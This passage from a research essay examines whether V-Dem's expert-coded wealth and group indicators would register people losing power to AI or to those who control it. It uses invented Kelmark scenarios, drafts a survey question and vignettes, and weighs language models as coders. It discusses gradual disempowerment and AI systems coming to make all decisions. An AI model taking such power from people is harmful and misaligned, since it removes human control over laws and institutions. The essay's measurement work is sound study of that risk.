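*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three ways people could lose power to AI, taken from work by Bales. AI systems could actively exercise power over people, make it harder for people to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. All three could happen to rich and poor alike. The invented figures below show why this is a problem for the wealth indicator.

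| Who influences important decisions | Wealthy people | Everyone else | AI systems | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2 |
| Wealthy people buy better AI advice and lobbying | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1 or 2 |
| AI systems make most decisions | 6% | 4% | 90% | Unclear |
| AI systems make all decisions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 or 0 |

In the last row, wealth brings no extra power, as a 4 requires. Average and poorer people have almost no influence, as a 0 requires, but the wealthy lack the near monopoly that a 0 also requires. A literal reading favors the 4. The indicator could therefore fall while the rich have better access to AI than everyone else, then rise as the rich lose control too.

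### When the group indicator would move

The heads of AI companies are not a social group in V-Dem's sense, so the group indicator would change only if gains and losses from AI differed by a trait such as region, language or religion.

Region is perhaps the social division most likely to reflect this shift in power. Suppose all of Kelmark's AI companies are on the coast, and coastal politicians begin to get their way on most national questions. The rating could then fall from 4 to 3, but it could fall to 2 only if the other groups permanently lost their share of power.

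Officials could also use AI against a group. If the government used surveillance to break up every coastal party and association, and plains and hill people permanently shared all offices, Kelmark would fit a 2. The rating would fall to 0 if a president gave control of the police drones only to hill people, who are a minority, and kept everyone else out of power. The group indicator would then show a large change that the wealth indicator might not show, or might even record as an improvement. But the group rating would not change if the president's inner circle came from all three language groups.

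### Other measures of disempowerment

Some recent work measures how much control people have in relation to AI, whereas V-Dem compares people with one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The paper explicitly leaves open how that influence is distributed among people. A world ruled by one person with obedient AI might therefore score high or low, depending on whose influence the assessor counts.

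The two approaches could complement each other. Low human agency with a high wealth rating would suggest that rich and poor had both lost control to AI, while high agency with a low rating would suggest that people, mainly the rich, were still in charge. However, the paper offers its number as conceptual shorthand, so someone would first have to find a way to estimate it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has data on individuals, from a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. It looked for signs that a person might come to hold false beliefs or hand over personal decisions. Some users asked for complete scripts for decisions that involved their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. In the user feedback examined, the potential for disempowerment increased over time, for reasons the study could not establish. These results reveal little about political power, because a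 country could have many such conversations and no change in who writes its laws. They might become more relevant if many people let an assistant tell them how to vote.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest political indicators that track how complex legislation is, how large a role AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Researchers could measure the complexity of laws without experts, by counting words and cross-references. But they would need expert judgments much like V-Dem's to assess whether elections still affect outcomes.

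### From thousands of wealthy people to four

The wealth indicator can also miss shifts in power in countries where the rich are already powerful. One example is Kelmark as first described, with a rating of 2. About 3,000 adults from its few hundred rich families decide tax, land and banking policy, while other people have a say on schools and local roads.

Over ten years, the estates, banks and newspapers come to depend on AI systems from four companies. The heads of these companies finance every major party, and their candidates replace most members of the old families in parliament. When landowners and AI companies compete for scarce electricity, the AI companies get it. The four company heads now decide tax, land and banking policy, while everyone else still has a say on schools and roads.

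Suppose wealthy people hold 80 percent of all influence over national policy both before and after the change. The original 3,000 held an average of 0.027 percent each, and the final four hold 20 percent each, 750 times as much. But category 2 applies when wealthy people have a very strong hold on power and others have influence only where the wealthy care less. Both remain true after the change, so an expert who leaves the rating at 2 is following the instructions correctly.

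Some experts might still change their rating from 2. One who thinks of "wealthy people" as the richest tenth could notice that nearly all of them have lost influence, conclude that wealth no longer counts for much, and choose a 3. Another might feel that rule by four people shouldn't get the same rating as rule by 3,000, and choose a 1. If one expert of each kind changed their rating and three others kept theirs at 2, the average would still be exactly 2.

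The shift in power from 3,000 people to four matters even if ordinary people lose nothing at first. Four people can agree on a plan more easily and have fewer potential rivalries among them. Landowners, bankers and manufacturers among the 3,000 often wanted different things, so workers and tenants could sometimes win by siding with one group against another. They would have far fewer such chances under the four. If the army also used the companies' AI systems, a coup would need the cooperation of very few people.

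Britain's industrial revolution may offer a milder historical comparison. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that people who own capital don't always keep their power, since English landed aristocrats lost theirs to entrepreneurs. Both groups were wealthy, so the correct answer on the wealth indicator would have changed only if the rest of the population had also gained or lost power.

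### What the indicators do well

V-Dem's questions don't depend on any theory about AI, so an expert coding the wealth indicator can count anything that gives the wealthy more power, including donations, a threat to cancel a contract or a method of persuasion that doesn't exist yet. A measure designed in 2026 around spending by AI companies, for example, would miss influence that came through a channel nobody had thought of.

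V-Dem's definition of power is also broad enough to cover many of the ways AI might shift it. Its six signs of power cover both an AI company keeping a safety law off the agenda and inspectors no longer enforcing one, neither of which would show up in data on parliamentary votes. If tenants in Kelmark keep winning votes on rent control but the housing ministry's AI system approves every exemption that landlords request, the expert has good reason to lower the rating.

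Most importantly, the scores already exist. The group series at Our World in Data begins in 1789, so researchers can see how the distribution of power changed before AI could have had much effect. Once AI has become important, it will be too late to collect ratings made beforehand. Researchers could also use the older data to test part of the theory about taxes. When oil prices soared in 1973, several governments quickly became less dependent on their citizens. If the theory is right and the wealth indicator is sensitive to such changes, scores in those countries should have fallen relative to scores in similar countries without oil. The test would be imperfect because some of the people who gained power were ministers or members of ruling families, and experts may have excluded them as officeholders.

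### Whether AI caused the change

A lower score on the wealth indicator doesn't show why the wealthy gained power. A court may have struck down limits on donations, unions may have been shrinking for decades, or AI may have made workers easier to replace. Often several of these will happen at once.

The long series helps show whether recent changes are unusual. Suppose that 5 percent of countries, or about nine out of 182, had a clear fall in an average decade before AI. If thirty countries had a clear fall between 2025 and 2035, something new would probably be happening, but a worldwide recession or growing pessimism among experts could explain it as well as AI could.

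Comparing countries that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late would be more informative. Suppose the wealth score falls by an average of 0.5 in thirty early adopters and by 0.3 in the other 152 countries, and that changes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance could plausibly explain it. Even a larger difference might be misleading. Governments that already favor business may adopt AI sooner, so the power of the wealthy could be partly a cause of adoption. A foreign company's AI could also reduce people's power in a late-adopting country, which would make the comparison understate AI's effect.

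*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds the comparison with a world without AI into its definition. For one person who takes advice from an AI system, it defines disempowerment at time t as

> Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is the value of what the person could have achieved without the AI, and E[V(t)] is the expected value of what they will achieve while still relying on it. Both use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have achieved outcomes worth 10 alone and can expect 7 with the AI, the index is 3. Good advice lowers the index and can make it negative. The paper leaves for later work the possibility that the AI changes what the person wants.

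Applying the same definition to Kelmark would require estimating how much power poorer citizens would have had if nobody had developed advanced AI. V-Dem's experts rate only the country as it is. If AI weakened the unions while a new election law strengthened poorer voters by the same amount, the wealth score would stay the same, and a researcher who looked only for a fall in the score would conclude that AI had had no effect.

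### Whether experts would see it

Experts can only rate what they know about. People who study political equality usually know who finances the parties and how strong the unions are. They are less likely to know which company's model a ministry uses to draft regulations, whether the ministry could replace it within a year, or what the contract says about withdrawal. Governments may keep such contracts secret, and ministers who avoid proposals that would annoy a supplier leave no record of doing so.

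Suppose one expert in five knows that Kelmark's government depends on an AI company. With five experts, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one knows, but only a 6 percent chance that at least three do. An informed expert would usually be alone or nearly alone in lowering the rating, and V-Dem's model might treat the difference as a sign of that expert's strictness or poor reliability.

Better public services could hide the problem too. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that relies on AI to look efficient, with less crime, less petty corruption and higher revenue. An expert who gets a tax refund in a day and reads that the economy is booming might think better of the country and rate it more generously on every question.

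*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may lose control so gradually that no one notices until they have given up authority. It suggests that repeated measurements, or methods like those used to forecast trends, might reveal the loss earlier. V-Dem repeats its measurements every year, but this won't help if most of its experts never learn the relevant facts.

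*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) examines a more concrete change, the decline in institutions' ability to do their own work. It proposes observable indicators and a model in which this ability falls by 8 percent a year, leaving less than half after nine years. The 8 percent figure is uncertain because some of the studies behind it measured losses of 10 to 15 percent a month, and even 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent over a year. Auditors could still look for such a decline, for example by asking a ministry to process a week of cases without its AI system. An expert who sees only the ministry's decisions would not notice the decline until the system failed or its owner made a demand.

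### Events of 2025 and 2026

Events in the United States show how hard it can be to turn news about AI companies into a rating. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state laws that regulate AI. Several large technology companies supported the ban, while state officials from both parties and child-safety groups opposed it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. But in December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

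The Senate vote is evidence against a 2 on the wealth indicator, since the companies lost on something they cared about a lot. The order is evidence in the other direction. An expert who thought it gave the wealthy a stronger hold on power could lower the rating starting December 11, but that would affect only 21 days, or 6 percent of the 2025 score. Many would probably leave the rating unchanged for the whole year and wait to see what the courts decided.

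The chip company Nvidia had more success that year. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to export the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Huang's access to the president suggests that wealth brings power, but the payment suggests that officials had considerable power over Nvidia. For an expert who already gave the country a 2, neither would be a strong reason to change that score.

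In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the AI models of Anthropic, another large AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it challenged the government in court. On the wealth question, this looks like a defeat for a rich company, which slightly favors a higher rating. For someone worried about AI-enabled coups, it is alarming because officials were trying to escape limits on what they could do with AI, but V-Dem's survey excludes that kind of power.

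The v16 data end in 2025, so v17, due in March 2027, is the first version whose scores the dispute with Anthropic could affect. The safer way to look for an effect is to compare 2025 and 2026 within v17, because V-Dem warns that comparing absolute index values between versions can be misleading. Even then, the 2026 score will reflect any effect of the dispute together with everything else that made wealthy Americans more or less powerful that year.

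## How a measure aimed at control of AI could be built

A measure aimed at control of AI would have to cover officials and foreign owners as well as a country's own wealthy people, because AI could give political power to any of them. None of the V-Dem questions discussed here covers all three, but some come closer than the wealth and group indicators and are useful models for a new measure.

### Existing questions that come closer

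In its regime survey, V-Dem asks experts which groups a government relies on to stay in power and which of them matters most. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem introduced this survey for v11, skipped it for v15 and brought it back for v16. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset on the same subject, which draws on about 1,000 country experts and sorts the supporters and opponents of roughly 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2020 into 14 categories.

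V-Dem's categories include business elites, agrarian elites and the military, but technology companies have no category of their own. If Kelmark's government came to depend on AI companies instead of landowners, experts would switch their answer from agrarian to business elites, but a shift from banks to AI companies would not change the answer because both count as business elites. The survey could also give early warning of a coup, because a president who had replaced her soldiers with drones would no longer rely on the military, and experts should stop selecting it.

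V-Dem also asks from which bodies the head of government "customarily seek[s] approval prior to making important decisions on domestic policy". In the 2025 codebook, Coppedge and colleagues list a foreign power, the ruling party in a one-party system, a royal council, the military, the head of state, a religious body and a tribal or ethnic council. Companies are not on the list, but experts can choose "other" and name the body in a text box. V-Dem releases these texts only on request. Searching them every year for the names of AI companies would be an easy first check.

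The Digital Society Survey, which V-Dem runs for a separate project, sounds more promising than it is. Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, list 37 questions about the internet and social media. None mentions AI or asks how much political power technology companies have. The closest are these:

- Whether the state regulates online content itself or leaves this to "private actors such as Internet service providers".
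- How often elites abuse defamation or copyright law to censor political speech online.
- How much social media use takes place on platforms that the government or its agents control.

A government can leave content rules to private companies because the companies are powerful or because it has little interest in the subject, so even the answers to the question on regulation are weak evidence about power.

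The survey separates what a government can do from what it does. One question is about how much of the country's internet access the government could shut down, "independent of whether it actually does so in practice". The possible answers are none, a quarter, half, three quarters and nearly all. Another question is about how often the government shuts access down. A new measure should make the same distinction, because an AI company may never need to cut off a ministry if everyone knows it could.

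### A draft question

The following question is an illustration. V-Dem does not use it, and nobody has tested it.

> **Question:** How much influence over important political decisions do people have because they control advanced AI?
>
> **Clarification:** People control advanced AI if they own the most capable AI systems or direct how others develop and use them. They may be company owners or managers, members of the government or military officers, and they may live abroad. Important political decisions include those on laws, taxes, public spending, elections and the use of police and soldiers. Influence includes keeping a proposal from coming to a vote, but excludes any influence these people would have without AI.
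>
> **0:** They get their way on nearly all important decisions, and no court, parliament or election can stop them.
>
> **1:** They get their way on most important decisions, even against broad opposition.
>
> **2:** They get their way on some important decisions that have little to do with AI, such as taxes or policing, but lose on most others.
>
> **3:** They get their way only on decisions about AI itself, such as safety rules or electricity for data centers.
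>
> **4:** Control of AI gives them no noticeable influence.

A higher number means more equality, as on V-Dem's two indicators. Unlike the wealth question, the draft covers people such as an engineer on an ordinary salary who decides what a model will refuse to do, or a president who commands police drones. The definition doesn't list products, because such lists go out of date. Mechkova and colleagues still give Friendster and Google+ as examples of social media, although both closed years ago.

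The last sentence of the clarification will be the hardest to apply, because experts have to judge how much AI adds to the influence that someone like a president already has. The order of the categories is also debatable, since people who write every rule on AI may matter more than people who win one fight over property tax. A pilot could show whether experts agree on the order.

Two short companion questions would cover what the draft leaves out. For the first, experts would estimate what share of essential public services the people who control AI could shut down, using the answer choices V-Dem uses for internet access. For the second, they would estimate how many people would have to agree to do it: fewer than 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, or more. The data would then show if power passed from thousands of people to four. Decisions that pass to AI systems themselves would need another measure,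 such as how often officials overrule the advice they get from AI.

### Two vignettes

These anchoring vignettes are also invented. They differ only in who controls the AI system.

> **Country B:** The tax office, the police and most ministries depend on one AI system, which the head of a private company controls. Parliament recently planned to raise the property tax and limit police surveillance, and most voters supported both plans. Parliament dropped them after the head of the company threatened to shut the system off. The same threat failed in disputes over pensions, school fees and farm subsidies.

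> **Country C:** The tax office, the police and most ministries depend on one AI system, which the president controls. Parliament recently prepared a higher property tax and a limit on police surveillance, and most voters supported both. The president threatened to shut the system off, and parliament dropped both plans. The same threat failed in disputes over pensions, school fees and farm subsidies.

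The correct answer is 2 in both cases. If experts gave Country C a higher rating on average, they would be discounting power that comes with public office, as instructed in V-Dem's political equality survey. Each expert should see only one version, chosen at random, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. The test would need about 250 experts per version, like the wealth vignettes proposed earlier.

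### Which experts to ask

Few political scientists know whether a ministry could replace its AI supplier within a year, though they usually know who won a dispute over taxes. A panel of twenty might therefore consist of ten political scientists and journalists, five people who have run or audited government computer systems, and five AI engineers. Engineers may be stricter or more lenient than political scientists, so all twenty should rate the same vignettes to make any such difference measurable.

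The main concern about impartiality would be ties to AI companies, including jobs, shares, consulting fees and research grants. Excluding everyone with such a tie could remove most of the engineers who understand the systems. A compromise would be to let people with ties supply facts but not ratings. Funding raises the same concern. Facebook helped to pay for the first round of the Digital Society Survey, and a survey on the power of AI companies would be hard to defend if those companies helped fund it.

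### Companies that act across borders

Experts should rate the country where a decision takes effect, even if the person who influenced it lives elsewhere. They should also name up to three people, companies or government bodies with the most influence through AI, and give the home country of each. If a foreign government could order a company to cut off Kelmark's hospitals from its AI services, the expert would name both the government and the company.

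Researchers could then add up the answers by company. If one company got the AI rules it wanted in 40 countries, each country might deserve a score of 3, which looks harmless on its own, but the totals would show the company's influence across all 40. To protect experts and avoid publishing rumors, the project could name a company only when at least three experts on a country had independently named it.

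### What more experts buy

With n experts who all have a reliability of 1, and ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the 68 percent interval extends 1/√(1 + n) on either side of the score. Two intervals therefore separate once the scores differ by more than

> 2 / √(1 + n)

If a share of the experts move down one category, the score falls by that share, however many experts there are. The last column of the table again shows the slow shift in Kelmark, where the latent score falls by 0.1 a year and every expert perceives the full fall.

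| Experts | Difference needed | Experts who must move one category | Year in which separation becomes likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 5 | 9th |
| 10 | 0.60 | 7 | 7th |
| 20 | 0.44 | 9 | 5th |
| 50 | 0.28 | 15 | 3rd |

Going from 5 to 20 experts saves about four years, and the next 30 experts save two more.

Adding experts doesn't remove an error they all share. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.3, going from five experts to fifty lowers the true uncertainty only from 0.51 to 0.33, while the published uncertainty falls from 0.41 to 0.14. The larger panel's estimate is more accurate, but its published uncertainty is much further below the true uncertainty.

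Fifty experts for each of 182 countries would be 9,100 people, well above the about 5,000 who have ever rated countries for V-Dem. Coppedge and colleagues write that V-Dem's funding covers expert fees, staff and infrastructure, but give no amounts. A more realistic target would be fifty experts for each of about a dozen countries that have large AI companies or depend heavily on AI, and five to ten for each of the others.

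### Asking experts more often

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists at several American universities, has surveyed scholars about democracy in the United States since 2017, usually several times a year. In November 2024, the scholars rated American democracy at an average of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. In February 2025, a few weeks into President Trump's second term, the average was 55. V-Dem released its first scores for 2025 in March 2026, thirteen months after that February survey.

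More than 500 scholars took part in the February survey. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and each survey had 500 respondents, the 12-point drop is more than nine times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. A shared mood might explain part of it, since American political scientists are mostly left of center and many were alarmed by the election result. Bright Line Watch also asks how well the country meets particular standards, including one on whether large campaign contributions determine policy. Answers to specific questions are easier to compare with events than an overall grade is.

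Few countries have 500 scholars who study their politics, but a smaller survey can be precise if the same people answer each time. If each round surveys fifty new experts whose answers have a standard deviation of one category, the standard error of the change between rounds is 0.2 categories. If the same fifty return and their individual changes have a standard deviation of half a category, the standard error is 0.07. Surveying fifty experts in each of twelve countries four times a year would require 2,400 short questionnaires. At an assumed $50 per questionnaire, expert fees would total $120,000 a year, before staff and software.

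Frequent surveys can also miss slow shifts. An expert who sees little change in each three-month period may never lower a rating, even if the changes over five years add up to a full category. Once a year, experts should therefore also compare the current situation with that of five years earlier.

### Language models as coders

Large language models could make readings much faster and cheaper. In an early experiment described in *Using Large Language Models to generate democracy scores*, GPT-3.5 and Claude produced thousands of yearly country scores with written justifications in a few hours. Using GPT-3.5 cost about $1.59, or less than a tenth of a cent per score if it produced at least 2,000 of them. Models that search for and read current documents would cost more, though probably still far less than experts.

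The evidence on language models' accuracy as coders is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2026) compared two models with V-Dem's experts. Both largely agreed with the experts for many countries. Where they disagreed, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too generous. Averaging two models can cancel such errors if they lean in opposite directions, but researchers can't count on this for a new model or question. Asking one model fifty times is no substitute for asking fifty experts, because every answer may contain the same error.

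The errors in that study concern optimism and pessimism about democracy, but a slant to the left or right may matter more on the wealth question. Many chat models give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, and a model with that slant might overestimate the power of the rich. Researchers could test for this slant with two vignettes that describe the same donations and votes but change the donors' politics. A question on control of AI adds a conflict of interest, since the model would be rating the influence of the company that built it. Swapping company names in a vignette would show whether that conflict affects its ratings.

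A model may also agree with V-Dem because it memorized V-Dem's scores, which are free to download and so are probably in its training data. Testing the model on years after its training data end would help to distinguish recall from judgment. For a new question, the model has no published scores to copy, but researchers also have no established ratings to check its answers against.

Models may do better when researchers give them a text to read. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, call expert reading of political texts "prohibitively expensive". They found that the average of several models' estimates of party positions on six issues correlated highly with the average ratings of country specialists. Reading contracts, draft laws and audit reports for signs of dependence on one AI supplier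 is a similar task, though it can't reveal a threat that nobody wrote down.

Maerz and Weidmann's *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes a more modest role for the models. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings, so a model would supply background facts with references for each country, year and indicator, and the experts would verify them.

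Giving experts verified background facts could help more than adding experts would. If only one in five experts knows that Kelmark's government depends on an AI company, ten out of fifty will lower their ratings by one category, and the score will fall by 0.2, less than the 0.28 required. If the background facts raised the informed share to three in five, a panel of twenty would be enough, because twelve experts would lower their ratings and only nine need to. But a mistake in the facts would mislead everyone who read them, so half the panel should first rate the country without them.

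### Deciding in advance what counts as a signal

Any large dataset contains some country whose score has just fallen. Researchers who look for the effects of AI only afterward can easily find a case that fits. To prevent this, they should publish a dated plan before the ratings come in, with rules such as these:

- **Data:** Compare years within one release, and keep every original rating.
- **Threshold:** Count a fall only if the model gives it a probability of at least 99.5 percent. If the model's probabilities are accurate and nothing has changed anywhere, 182 countries will produce about one false alarm per comparison. A threshold of 95 percent would produce about nine.
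- **Comparison countries:** Choose the early and late adopters of AI now, using data on how governments and companies use it, and match them on income, type of government and past trends.
- **Unrelated questions:** Name questions that control of AI should not affect, and check whether their scores fall too.

Under the simplified formula, reaching a probability of 99.5 percent requires a fall of about 1.5 with five experts, 0.8 with twenty and 0.5 with fifty. A strict threshold is therefore little use for detecting early shifts in countries with few experts.

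Comparing groups of countries also has limits. If changes in countries' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and half of the 182 countries adopt AI early, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between the two halves. To detect a difference of 0.2 equally reliably, they would need about 280 countries. With only 182, a difference smaller than 0.25 would not prove that AI had an effect, and finding no such difference would not rule one out.

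Vote buying would make a good unrelated question. V-Dem already asks experts about it in election years, and whether parties hand out cash has little to do with who controls AI. But experts who have become gloomier about politics might lower both ratings. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for democratic decline. If the AI score fell by 0.5 and the vote-buying score by 0.4, gloom could explain most of the fall in the AI score. If the vote-buying score did not change, gloom would be a much weaker explanation.

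The plan should also specify a result that would count against the theory. For example, researchers could commit to reporting no support for it if, by 2035, scores in early-adopting countries have fallen no further than those in the comparison group.
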